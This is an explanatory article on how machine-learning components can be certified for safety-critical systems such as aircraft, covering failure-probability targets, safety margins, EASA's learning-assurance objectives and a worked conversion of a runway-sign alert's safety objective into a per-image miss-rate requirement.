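# Certifying machine learning components in engineered systems and giving engineers usable safety margins

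## What certification asks for, and what engineers mean by a safety margin

Airliners, cars, industrial robots, infusion pumps and reactor protection systems can injure or kill people when they malfunction, so an authority or accredited body usually examines evidence that they are acceptably safe before they enter service. Certification is the formal finding that concludes this examination. Here the term includes type approval for cars and conformity assessment for machinery and medical devices. For most of its history, certification dealt with parts that engineers had specified in advance, such as a bracket, a relay or a program written to a list of requirements. Manufacturers now also seek approval for learned components, whose behaviour comes from a model trained on data, such as a neural network that finds pedestrians in a camera image.

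A system can be approved even if some risk remains. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines safety risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. A system counts as safe when its risk is below a tolerable level. That level varies with context, so the same aircraft has a different tolerable risk in airline service than in military service.

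### From hazard to finding

Civil aviation documents its certification procedure in unusual detail. The US Federal Aviation Administration's circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains one accepted way to satisfy the agency's safety rule for the systems of large aeroplanes.

The manufacturer starts by identifying hazards early in the design, listing the ways each function of the aeroplane could fail or misbehave. The list can be short even when the technology is complicated. For a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change of wind that can force a landing aircraft into the ground, the FAA sums up the potential failures as false alerts, misleading information and loss of the prediction.

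The manufacturer then grades each of these failure conditions by its effect on the aeroplane, the crew and everyone else. The grade sets the safety objective, which is the highest acceptable probability of the condition.

| Severity | Typical effect | Acceptable average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | about 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less |
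| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aeroplane | about 10⁻⁹ or less |

The average covers the whole life of the fleet. If 1,000 aeroplanes each fly 60,000 hours, a condition with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour has an expected count of 0.06 over the total of 60 million hours, so it will probably never happen to any aircraft of the type.

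The figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour comes from rough estimates that British regulators made in the 1960s while working on Concorde. They put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to the aircraft's systems, which left 10⁻⁷ for all system causes together. Because adding up every hazard proved impractical, they assumed that an aeroplane has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹. The FAA has kept the values because aircraft designed to them have proved acceptably safe in service, and it states that they are not accident-rate goals.

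A second requirement is that no single failure, regardless of its probability, may cause a catastrophic condition. The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. On that reading, failures of two copies of the same neural network processing the same image would count as a single failure.

Severity also sets the assurance level, which determines how rigorously the developer must work. Aviation uses development assurance levels (DAL) from E up to A, general industry uses safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 up to 4, and carmakers use automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) from A up to D. The applicant finally assembles evidence from design reviews, analyses, simulator sessions, ground tests and flight tests, and the authority makes its finding. The FAA will not accept a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ on its own if experience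 indicates that the condition can occur.

### Random failures and design errors

The probability scale suits parts that fail at random and at known rates. A supplier with records on ten thousand valves knows roughly how often one sticks, and engineers can combine that rate with others to calculate how often the whole system fails. Design errors cause what engineers call systematic failures. If a programmer types a wrong limit into a controller, every copy has the mistake from the start and fails whenever conditions expose it. According to Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C*, a supplier's guide to the main standard for airborne software, the industry has no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for such errors.

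Aviation controls mistakes in requirements, design and implementation through the development process. The FAA asks for development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to show that the developer has found and corrected these mistakes. Goodloe's NASA paper, *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, describes one such task. For the most critical airborne software, testers must drive every decision in the code, and every condition within a decision, to each of its possible outcomes. This testing gives grounds for believing that few mistakes remain, but it does not produce a failure rate.

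Learned components fit this division badly. A neural network doesn't wear out, and the same input produces the same mistake, so its mistakes are systematic. But reviewers cannot trace them to a faulty line of code. The code that runs a network also has so few branches that, as Goodloe points out, testers can easily reach full coverage and learn almost nothing from it. Developers can measure how often the model errs over a sample of inputs. This error rate resembles the failure rate of a valve, except that it depends on which inputs the model receives. The same pedestrian detector might err on one image in a thousand in a sunny city and on one in twenty in snow.

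### Load, capacity and the factor of safety

Designers have long used margins to allow for what they cannot foresee. The FAA's principles of fail-safe design include redundancy, isolation, and margins or factors of safety "to allow for any undefined or unforeseeable adverse conditions".

In its classical form, a safety margin compares a load with a capacity. The factor of safety is the capacity divided by the greatest load that designers expect in service, which aircraft engineers call the limit load. US rules prescribe a factor of 1.5 for external loads on the structure of large aeroplanes. A spar with a limit load of 100 kilonewtons must therefore withstand an ultimate load of 150 kilonewtons. If it breaks at 165 kilonewtons, it is 10 per cent stronger than required, which structural engineers report as a margin of safety of 0.1.

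According to *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft* by Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, the US Army's air arm adopted the safety factor of 1.5 in 1930 and made it a formal design requirement in 1934, when aircraft with roughly that reserve were flying safely. The number was not derived from a theory. Various spacecraft use 1.4.

Zipay and colleagues wrote their paper because they kept meeting experienced engineers who expected too much of the safety factor. The factor covers loads above the limit load, bending beyond what the limit load produces, and parts that are within tolerance but thinner than the stress analysis assumed. It does not cover analysis mistakes, poor design, variation in material strength, or manufacturing defects. Engineers control those separately, for example by testing enough samples of an alloy to establish a statistically based strength value. Even with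 those controls, a large enough load can exceed the reserve. In 1966 a BOAC Boeing 707 broke up over Gotemba, Japan, after turbulence imposed a gust load far above the design limit.

A safety factor of 1.5 is adequate for wings because engineers also know the range of loads well, test the materials, and inspect the parts. Using the same factor for a component without that knowledge would provide very little of that safety.

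### Margin against uncertainty

A factor of safety leaves out how well engineers know the load and the capacity. The US nuclear weapons laboratories, which have had to assess warheads without test explosions since 1992, use a method that accounts for this, called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). A 2009 National Academies review illustrates it with a detonator that needs 100 ± 5 volts to fire and a firing system that supplies 150 ± 10 volts. The margin M is 50 volts, the total uncertainty U is 15 volts, and the ratio M/U is 3.3.

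The supplied voltage is also 1.5 times the required one, the same factor as for the wing. Keep that factor and vary only the uncertainties, and the detonator's prospects change a good deal:

| Voltage needed | Voltage supplied | Factor of safety | M/U | Worst-case surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ± 5 | 150 ± 10 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 35 volts |
| 100 ± 15 | 150 ± 25 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 10 volts |
| 100 ± 20 | 150 ± 40 | 1.5 | 0.83 | −10 volts |

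With the widest ranges, a detonator that needs 120 volts can receive 110 and fail. When M/U falls below 1, the range of voltages the supply might deliver overlaps the range a detonator might need.

M/U also depends on how the two uncertainties are combined. Adding them assumes that both are at their worst at the same time. For independent random variations, engineers often take the square root of the sum of the squares, here √(5² + 10²) ≈ 11.2 volts, which raises the original detonator's score to 4.5 with no change to the hardware. An M/U value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how U was calculated. The National Research Council, the arm of the Academies that carried out the review, found that the laboratories' differing definitions could hinder communication and urged them to agree on a common set. *Ideas underlying quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU)*, a white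 paper from Sandia, one of the three laboratories, stresses the need to separate random variation, which testing cannot remove, from lack of knowledge, which testing can reduce.

M/U is not a probability either. Converting 3.3 into a chance of failure requires an estimate of how often the voltages fall outside their ranges. The National Academies reviewers considered the ratio most effective for tracking changes in a system over time, such as the aging of a component.

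### Machine learning in brief

A learned component also has something like a load and a capacity, though both are harder to identify. In supervised learning, the most common approach, developers collect examples labeled with the right answers, such as street images in which people have marked the pedestrians. The model contains adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions of them. Training automatically adjusts these parameters to reduce a loss function, which measures the model's errors on the examples.

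A model generalises if it gives right answers on inputs that were absent from its training data. A low loss on the training examples is weak evidence of this, because a model can fit their peculiarities. The National Academies committee points out that even zero training loss guarantees nothing about performance on new images, and that the proven statistical bounds rest on assumptions that do not hold in practice. Developers therefore hold back part of their data as a test set and measure the model's errors on it.

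Once training ends, developers can freeze the model by fixing its parameters, so that the version in service is the one they tested. If a model keeps learning in operation, its test results are from an earlier version than the one in service.

Freezing a model does not stop its surroundings from changing. Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build and test a model and the data it receives in use. The cause may be a new camera, a first winter, or a type of scooter that came on the market after the team took its pictures. Testing on images from the same collection as the training images will not reveal the problem. Engineers would like to say in advance which inputs the training data cover, but the committee explains that this is hard because images have so many pixels that every image is far from every other, and because many projects train on data gathered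 for another purpose.

### A margin that an engineer can act on

An actionable margin, in the sense that the term has from here on, is a safety margin that meets four conditions:

- Its unit is a quantity that the designer controls, such as a distance, a load or a speed.
- It carries a probability and a confidence level.
- It holds for stated operating conditions.
- It comes with an action that the system takes when the margin runs out.

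In an example with invented numbers, a driverless warehouse truck uses a neural network to estimate the distance to obstacles. Engineers have established by testing, with 95 per cent confidence, that at up to 2 metres per second and under the hall's normal lighting, the network overestimates the distance by more than 0.4 metres in at most one approach in a thousand. The designer adds 0.4 metres to the braking distance, and the truck brakes when the estimated distance falls to that total. It also stops if the lights fail. The one in a thousand limits how often the truck makes this error, while the 95 per cent means that if the engineers repeated the whole test campaign many times, about 95 campaigns in 100 would give a correct bound.

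Saying that a model is "97 per cent accurate" does not give engineers a safety margin. The National Academies quote 97.0 per cent as the best result on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. The figure comes from a 2019 paper, but a newer and higher score would have the same defects. A designer cannot set the share of correct labels in the way they can set a following distance. The percentage also has no confidence level. Three errors in 100 images and 1,500 errors in 50,000 both give 97 per cent, but the smaller test is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 91 to 99 per cent. The figure applies to benchmark conditions, with no weather, speed or camera specified. And because nothing flags the errors when they occur, a designer has no event that could trigger a response.

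The committee compares the 97 per cent with an error rate of 10⁻⁹, which it calls a common baseline for safety-critical systems, and concludes that existing machine learning methods cannot close the gap alone. The conclusion is sound, but the first figure is measured per image, while aviation counts hazardous events per flight hour. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, and 3 per cent of those is 1,080 wrong labels. Perhaps none of them causes a hazardous event, or perhaps one does, so the size of the gap depends on what the rest of the system does with a wrong label.

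### Two engineering communities

The National Academies committee attributes much of the difficulty to differences in how safety engineers and machine learning researchers work. Safety engineers write a functional specification for each component, analyse its failure modes and expect to trace its behaviour back to a requirement. Machine learning researchers start from data, look for general methods that work across many environments, and concentrate on how a component performs in isolation. For a learned component, the specification is in effect the set of training examples. Goodloe gives the example of a bird classifier, whose developers may have gigabytes of photographs even though nobody can write down exactly what constitutes a hummingbird.

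The committee's most important finding is that the two communities have different methods, standards and cultures, which they must reconcile before machine learning can deliver its benefits in safety-critical systems. It says that the two have minimal contact and that machine learning researchers appear ready to enter safety-critical fields without examining all the risks. This is the collective judgement of the committee's experts as of the end of 2024, and the committee offers no measurement to support it.

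It proposes that researchers build components that quantify their uncertainty for each input, detect inputs outside their competence and tolerate a known range of disturbances. It also proposes that safety engineers accept that learned components will never be perfect and design systems that can handle their failures, for instance by including radar and lidar that still work when the camera's object recognition fails.

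The divide is wider for some tasks than for others. Goodloe observes that engineers already know how to build airborne collision avoidance by conventional means, so they can write precise requirements for a network that does the same job and test it against them. For perception they have no such requirements, and the only specification is a large data set.

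## Evidence about the operating conditions, the data and the training

The software checks in the DO-178C standard show little about how a neural network will behave in flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore drafted an additional process for machine learning components, which focuses on their operating conditions, data and training.

### How a neural network passes the software checks

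Under DO-178C, developers write requirements for the software, refine them into more detailed ones and then write the code. Every line must trace back to a requirement. Testers derive their tests from the requirements and record which parts of the code the tests exercise, a measure called structural coverage. The coverage required depends on the design assurance level (DAL). At DAL C the tests must execute every statement, and at DAL B they must also take every decision both ways. DAL A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires testers to show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own.

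Suppose a program raises the spoilers, the panels that cut a wing's lift after landing, when the wheels carry weight and the throttles are at idle. Three tests achieve MC/DC, one with both conditions true, one with only the wheels loaded and one with only the throttles at idle. If the program also contains a branch that no requirement mentions, the tests will probably miss it, but the coverage record will show that the branch did not run, which helps testers find unintended behaviour.

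A neural network is made of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products and a constant. In the most common design, it passes on the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The program that runs the network consists of a few loops around this arithmetic and one comparison to check the sign.

Tracing this program is easy, since a detailed requirement such as "multiply the layer's inputs by its weights" accounts for each line. But the network's behaviour comes from its weights, which are learned in training, and no engineer can match one weight among millions to a requirement. Full coverage of the program is also easy to achieve, because a single image runs through every loop and so executes every statement. Some sums will be negative and others positive, so the comparison goes both ways. It contains only one condition, so MC/DC is complete too. Bezzecchi,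 Fabre and Cofer, who all work for aerospace manufacturers, confirm in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that one test case can give 100 per cent coverage.

Replacing the trained weights with random numbers would leave every trace link and coverage figure unchanged. Requirements-based testing is still useful, because tests that compare outputs with correct answers would detect the change. But testers can no longer use full coverage to judge whether they have tested enough.

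### A second V

Engineers draw conventional development as a V, with requirements on the left, implementation at the bottom and verification on the right. In a joint project, EASA and Daedalean, a developer of aircraft vision systems, adapted this diagram to machine learning as a W, which appears in EASA's *CoDANN II* (2021). The first V covers training and verifying the model, and the second covers putting it on the aircraft's hardware and verifying it again.

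Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, sets numbered objectives for each stage. The paper is not binding, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the agency had yet to respond to comments on its first proposed rules. EASA uses the term "learning assurance" for the planned actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the component performs as specified and generalises.

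| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Objectives and their purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | System requirements, description of the intended operation | Component requirements, operational design domain, data quality requirements | DA-02 to DA-09: state what the component must do, and where |
| Data management | Operational design domain, data quality requirements, raw data | Separate training, validation and test sets | DM-01 to DM-07: make the data fit the domain |
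| Learning management | Component requirements, data sets | Model type, loss function, acceptable error levels, generalisation bounds | LM-01 to LM-04: fix the choices and limits before training |
| Training | Training and validation sets | Trained model, training records | LM-05 to LM-07: make the training reproducible |
| Verification of the trained model | Trained model, test set | Measured performance, stability and robustness | LM-08 to LM-15: check the model on unseen data |
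| Implementation | Description of the trained model | Executable model for the target hardware | IMP-01 to IMP-05: convert the model under control |
| Verification on the target | Executable model, test set | Comparison with the trained model | IMP-06 to IMP-11: show that conversion did no harm |
| Independent checks | Records of all earlier stages | Confirmation, or a list of gaps | DM-08, LM-16, IMP-12: find what the team missed |

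In practice, teams return to earlier stages, for example to collect more images after a poor result on the test set. They keep every data set and tool used to produce the frozen model under version control.

### Stating where the component must work

EASA describes operating conditions separately for the whole system (the operational domain) and for the learned component (the operational design domain). In a hypothetical system that uses a neural network to find the runway in camera images during an approach, the operational domain might list weather, time of day, runway types and approach angles. The operational design domain would repeat the conditions relevant to the network and add those specific to the camera images, such as contrast, brightness and blur from vibration. Developers must trace each of the component's parameters to its system-level counterpart where one exists.

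The two sets of ranges need not match. The component's domain can be narrower if the network does not perform well enough in the worst weather the aircraft may fly in, and the rest of the system must then handle that weather. In rare cases the component's domain can be wider, for example if the team improves performance by training on approaches steeper than the aircraft will fly. A range can also depend on another parameter. For example, a runway network might have to work from five kilometres in clear air and from two in haze.

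People understand conditions such as "winter" and "rural background", but no sensor measures them, so subject experts have to review whether the list of conditions is correct and complete. The requirements must also provide for monitoring the operating domain in service and detecting inputs outside it.

Developers will discover limits that nobody foresaw. If they find that the runway network fails when the sun is just above the runway, they have to add a requirement that doesn't trace to any higher-level requirement. EASA calls this a derived requirement and wants it passed to the people assessing the safety of the whole system, since they may have assumed that the network works at sunset.

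These descriptions partly replace the traceability that a network lacks. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's account of the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, EASA now calls the two domains a "proxy" for traceability. A reviewer can check whether an input lay within the declared conditions even when the output cannot be traced to a requirement. This is a weaker check, because a network can be wrong well inside its domain.

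### A domain for collision avoidance

EASA states objectives but leaves the method to applicants. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), Werner, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center propose a method and try it on airborne collision avoidance.

ACAS X, the system behind the case, advises pilots on how to avoid another aircraft. It looks up its advice in precalculated data that is so large that certified avionics have trouble storing it. A neural network can approximate the data in far less memory but loses some accuracy, so researchers have proposed a hybrid called Safety Net that keeps the stored answers correct. The team's test system, PyCASX, uses such neural networks.

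Their method has five steps, each of which produces a document that the next step needs:

1. Describe the current system, the reason for changing it, the proposed system, the division of tasks with the pilot, and operational scenarios. Some scenarios must take the system outside its design conditions.
2. Write the operational domain as a table.
3. Break the system into functions and decide which of them a learned component will perform.
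4. Derive the component's operational design domain, with a range and a distribution for each parameter.
5. Use that domain to choose the network's inputs.

The operational domain and the component's domain are described in different terms. A system-level description of collision avoidance covers airspace, traffic and types of aircraft. A network that replaces a lookup table takes as input the quantities that index the table. In the vertical logic of ACAS X, these include the height difference between the two aircraft, their climb or descent rates, and the time left before they lose horizontal separation. A data team can divide a range of climb rates into intervals and see which ones are empty, which it could not do with a term like "converging traffic". The distribution of the data also matters, because encounters with only a few seconds left are rare and a wrong advisory does the most harm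 in them.

Werner and colleagues report that their domain is more detailed than the others defined for the same use. The added detail helps the later stages, which take their data requirements from the domain, but it is not evidence that a network trained within the domain makes fewer mistakes. They also say that the method serves only seven of EASA's objectives and cannot support a complete assurance case.

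Collision avoidance is also a favourable case because the table gives the correct answer for any entry, so developers can produce as many labelled examples as they like. Developers working with runway camera images have no such table. EASA normally wants real-world test data, but it allows an exception for surrogate models, which imitate a trusted calculation.

### Complete and representative data

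Data are complete if they cover the whole operational design domain, including its corners. They are representative if they are independent samples from the distribution the component will encounter. A dataset can meet one criterion and fall short on the other. If one approach in a hundred takes place in snow, a random sample of 1,000 approaches is representative but includes only about ten in snow. A set in which half the approaches are in snow covers that condition well but overstates how common it is.

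The share of snowy approaches in a test set affects the error rate that a team reports. If a network misses the runway in 0.1 per cent of clear approaches and 5 per cent of snowy ones, and 1 per cent of approaches in service are snowy, its error rate in service is about 0.15 per cent. A test set that is half snowy approaches would give 2.55 per cent. Developers can collect extra snowy examples and correct the error rate afterwards, but only if they know how often snowy approaches occur in service. EASA names obtaining reliable information about such distributions as one of the main difficulties in judging completeness.

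Engineers can measure completeness by cutting each parameter's range into intervals, which divides the domain into cells, and counting the examples in each cell. Six parameters with ten intervals each give a million cells. A data set of a million images would average one image per cell, and the blur, background and lighting within a cell could still vary greatly.

Engineers can use standard statistical tests, such as the chi-square and Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, to check whether a dataset is representative. These tests compare the measured distribution of a parameter, such as altitude or brightness, with the expected one. EASA warns that such simple parameters may be too shallow for images, because nobody can codify every possible background. Another option is a discriminator, a function trained to give a high probability to data from inside the domain and a low one to data from outside.

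To find more practical methods, EASA looked to a research project called Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), part of the EU's Horizon Europe programme. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* describes its purpose as recommending methods and tools for meeting the requirements on learned components, with the W-shaped process as the reference. Issue 02 drew on the project's interim results, which put forward four techniques for data:

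- Principal component analysis projects the data onto the two or three directions in which they vary most, so that people can look at a plot. Dense clusters and empty areas suggest gaps.
- Graph-based analysis, for data with few features, follows each example down a tree of feature combinations and shows how much of the set shares each pattern.
- Entropy-based analysis measures how complex the examples are, and can reveal regions so complex that the set probably contains too few of them.
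- Sample-wise similarity analysis compares one data set with another, such as the training set with the test set.

These techniques find suspicious places in the data, which people must then interpret. An evenly filled plot is a reasonable goal for completeness, but real operations are uneven, so a representative data set could fill the plot unevenly. A two-dimensional plot also hides most of the ways images differ. The project's result on completeness is modest. According to EASA, completeness must be assessed case by case with several methods, which usually takes extensive expert work and judgement.

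Besides the training and test sets, developers set aside a validation set to help them choose between models. For safety-related applications, the test set must not share any data points with the other two.

### Limits on what training can promise

Before training starts, the developer records the model's architecture, the loss function, the acceptable levels of error, and how much small disturbances may change the result. Issue 02 excludes components that continue to learn in service. For objective LM-04, the hardest at this stage, the applicant gives quantifiable generalisation bounds, which are limits on how much worse the model may do on new inputs than on its training data.

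Statistical learning theory supplies such bounds. One that EASA quotes is

G < √[(d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

where G is the gap between the error rate in training and the one in operation, N is the number of training examples, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The quantity d, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the model family is.

For a simple model with d = 10, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most about 3 percentage points. Neural networks are far more flexible, and a d of one million is modest for them. With that d and ten million examples, the bound on the gap is 55 percentage points, so a network that errs on 1 per cent of its training images could err on 56 per cent of new ones without contradicting the bound. Reducing the bound to one percentage point would take about 125 billion examples.

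EASA acknowledges that bounds for large models are often too loose to use without an unreasonable amount of data. It suggests bounds that do not depend on the model's complexity, which developers can obtain from a large test set. Both kinds assume that the examples come from the conditions of use, so unrepresentative examples undermine the bound however many there are. EASA expected MLEAP to refine the methods for generalisation and robustness. In its summary for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) still lists these methods, together with data completeness and representativeness, as central to making AI assurance practicable.

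During training, the developer records the learning curves and validation results. Objective LM-07 concerns bias and variance. A model family has high bias when it is too simple to capture the task, and high variance when a slightly different training set would give a very different model. A network with high variance is hard to assure because evidence about one training run supports few conclusions about the next. EASA therefore asks for evidence that the training process is reproducible, and lets developers choose a simpler model that meets the performance target over a more complex one that performs slightly better.

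### Checking the model twice

The team now runs the trained model on the test set and sends the measured performance to the safety assessment. It also checks stability, the output's response to expected fluctuations such as sensor noise, and robustness under adverse conditions. The robustness tests cover snow and fog, inputs from outside the domain, and adversarial cases constructed to make the model fail. Mathematical proof looks promising here, but EASA notes that current methods appear limited to local evaluations.

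If a model fails on the test set and engineers change it because of the results, that set has influenced the model and no longer counts as unseen. The engineers may then need to collect a new test set, a problem that conventional software testing does not have.

Developers usually train the model on powerful computers, but it has to run on a small one in the aircraft. To prepare it, they freeze the model, remove the parts needed only for training, convert it to another format and perhaps change how it stores numbers. Any change that alters the model's behaviour, such as removing weak connections, has to go back to the learning stage.

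The resulting code goes through the usual software process. DO-178C works well here because the requirement to reproduce the trained model to within a stated tolerance is precise. The team then runs the same test set on the executable model and explains any difference in the results. Graphics processors and other AI accelerators remain a problem because the existing hardware guidance does not cover their unusual features.

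The last stage, which EASA calls verification of verification, resembles the coverage analysis of ordinary software, except that it concerns the domain. Reviewers reassess the domain and confirm that the test data cover it. They also check that the performance tests cover every pair of its parameters. Six parameters with ten intervals each give 1,500 pairings of intervals, which is an achievable number to test, compared with a million full combinations. However, a network that fails only when the sun is low, the runway is wet and the approach is steep may still pass, because the tests need not include all three conditions at once.

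### What Proposed Issue 03 changes

EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 in June and accepted comments until 12 August. The proposal extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and to symbolic AI, which reasons over explicit rules and knowledge. Issue 02 covered only systems that assist people or work with them, and the proposal adds Level 3 systems, which operate with the human user remote or absent.

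According to mefby, the W-shaped development process remains, but its left half now covers managing scenarios and knowledge bases as well as data sets. A new concept, net safety benefit, would let applicants lower the required assurance level by one step if they can show that the system makes operations safer overall. EASA would exclude catastrophic failure conditions and set a minimum level. Judging process evidence correctly would then matter more, because a safety benefit elsewhere could justify less rigorous development.

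### Good process and low failure rates

A developer could meet every objective in the table and still have a network that fails too often. The safety assessment needs a probability of failure per flight hour for each component it combines, including the hardware, and records of careful data collection do not provide one for the network.

The FAA has a related objection to ED-324/ARP6983, the standard that a joint European and American industry group is writing around the same W-shaped process. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA thinks the draft emphasises the development process over evaluation of the deployed model. It would rather have applicants write requirements on measurable properties of the model, including its expected error, the statistical confidence in that figure, its sensitivity to changes in the input, and its behaviour inside and outside the domain.

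Defenders of learning assurance can answer that aviation already accepts process evidence for conventional software, for which nobody calculates a failure rate either. They can add that the W-shaped process measures the model after training and again on the target hardware, and passes both results to the safety assessment. Their stronger argument is that learning assurance helps show whether those measurements apply to flight. A test-set error rate is evidence about performance in flight only if the set matches the operating conditions and played no part in training, and EASA treats complete and representative data as a prerequisite for any claim about unseen inputs.

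I find this last point convincing as a reason to do the work.

It does not give the failure rate, though, and the comparison with conventional software is too favorable to learned components. Coverage analysis can expose an unintended branch in conventional software, and decades of service have shown how such software behaves, but learned components have neither advantage.

Regulators and standards writers have limited the process accordingly. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept learned components only if they have no parts at levels A or B. They also report that the first edition of ED-324/ARP6983 covers only levels C and D, because the group writing it could not agree on guidance for the higher levels. The edition was due in mid-2026, but by June ELISA's workshop slides, *AI-based Tooling* (2026), listed it for the end of the year.

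*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), by a NASA team, lists kinds of evidence for regulators, from the requirements and data through to the integrated component. The team considers them relevant and necessary but leaves open how much evidence would be sufficient for a component of a given criticality.

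## Turning a system safety target into a requirement on the model

The National Academies committee compared 97 per cent accuracy per image with an error rate of 10⁻⁹ but gave the second figure no unit. The first chapter of its report calls the 10⁻⁹ a failure rate. Frueh (2025), in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, a feature that quotes the committee's chair, George Pappas, says it means that a system is free of errors 99.9999999 per cent of the time. The gap can't be calculated until both figures are rates for the same event.

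To convert a system safety target into a requirement on the model, an engineer has to know how many images go into each decision, how the system combines them, and how often it makes such a decision per hour of operation. It also matters a great deal whether the model's errors on those images tend to occur together.

### An alert for runway signs

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through a conversion from a safety objective to a test score. The example is an aircraft emergency braking system, adapted from a case study by Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024), *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*. A forward-facing camera films the ground ahead of a taxiing aircraft, and a neural network detects the "No Entry" signs that mark restricted areas of an airport. When the system confirms a sign, it alerts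 the crew. It can also brake automatically, but Pai leaves that function out.

The pilots are meant to see the signs themselves, and the alert helps if they are distracted. Losing the alert is therefore a minor failure condition, with a safety objective of 10⁻³ per flight hour. This classification depends on how the network is used and could be very different for the same network in another system. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes a similar sign detector and notes that it could need assurance level B or A, depending on the category of aircraft, if its output fed an autonomous control system.

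Pai divides the objective among the components using a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back through the combinations of failures that can cause it. A missing alert can come from the warning system, the braking controller, other hardware failures, or the learned component not confirming the sign. Dmitriev and colleagues had treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function in their tree. Pai separates the two events because an alert can fail to appear while all the equipment is working.

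Fault trees in aviation normally give probabilities only to hardware failures and leave programming errors to development assurance. Pai departs from this by including the learned component, on the grounds that its errors, though systematic, still have a frequency, because chance enters through which images arrive. The probability of failure is then the combined probability of all the inputs that the model gets wrong:

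P(failure) = Σ Pr(x), summed over every input x for which the model's answer is incorrect.

The result varies with the conditions, just as the pedestrian detector's error rate differed between sun and snow. A requirement of this kind is meaningful only for a stated operational design domain, and only while the mix of inputs stays roughly the same.

The fault tree allows the learned component 4 × 10⁻⁴ failures per flight. Pai assumes that an aircraft meets two "No Entry" signs on an average four-hour flight, and therefore halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, which here means one approach to one sign. The objective for the alert permits 4 × 10⁻³ failures over four hours, so the learned component gets a tenth of the total and the other causes share the rest.

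| What the limit applies to | Limit | Counted per |
|---|---|---|
| Failure of the alert | 10⁻³ | flight hour |
| Missed signs, the learned component's share | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | flight |
| Failure to confirm a sign that is there | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | taxi operation |
| True miss rate of the network | 0.124 | image |
| Miss rate of the network in testing | 0.1 | test image |

The last two rows give the requirement on the model, which depends on how many images the system can collect before it is too late to stop.

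### The distance left for taking pictures

Pai takes four figures from the earlier study: a top taxi speed of 30 knots (15.4 metres per second), a pilot reaction time of 3 seconds, a maximum deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, and a detection distance of at most 85 metres. At 30 knots the aircraft rolls 46 metres before the pilot brakes and another 20 metres while braking, for a total of 66 metres. That leaves 19 of the 85 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for the system to view the sign and decide. Using twelve images in that time requires about ten per second.

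The 19 metres is a safety margin in a unit that engineers can use, and small changes to the assumptions alter it a good deal:

| Taxi speed | Reaction time | Deceleration | Distance to stop | Left for collecting images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 knots | 3 s | 6 m/s² | 66 m | 19 m, or 1.2 s |
| 30 knots | 4 s | 6 m/s² | 82 m | 3 m, or 0.2 s |
| 30 knots | 3 s | 3 m/s² | 86 m | none |
| 20 knots | 3 s | 6 m/s² | 40 m | 45 m, or 4.4 s |

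With half the braking, as might happen on a slippery taxiway, the aircraft overruns the sign even if the network detects it perfectly at 85 metres. If the reaction takes one second longer, there is time for about two images instead of twelve. A lower speed limit would help in both cases, but a better network would not. An operator who wanted a larger margin could have crews taxi at 20 knots in the rain.

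### From one sign to one image

The system confirms a sign when the network detects it in at least six of the twelve images, in any order. It fails when seven or more images are misses. If every image has the same probability p of a miss, and the misses are independent of each other, the number of misses follows the binomial distribution, the same one that gives the number of heads in twelve tosses of a biased coin. The probability of failing to confirm the sign is then

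P(fail) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the twelve images are the misses.

| Miss rate per image | Probability of failing to confirm the sign |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.124 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.15 | 7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.2 | 4 × 10⁻³ |

The allowance of 2 × 10⁻⁴ corresponds to a miss rate of about 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1. If misses are independent, a network that misses one sign image in ten therefore meets a target of 99.98 per cent per sign.

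The result depends heavily on that assumption. If missing the sign were a catastrophic condition, and the objective fell from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁹ with everything else unchanged, the allowance per sign would be 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, yet the formula would still allow a miss rate of about 0.016 per image. An objective a million times stricter would tighten the requirement on the network only about eightfold, which should make an engineer suspicious of the formula.

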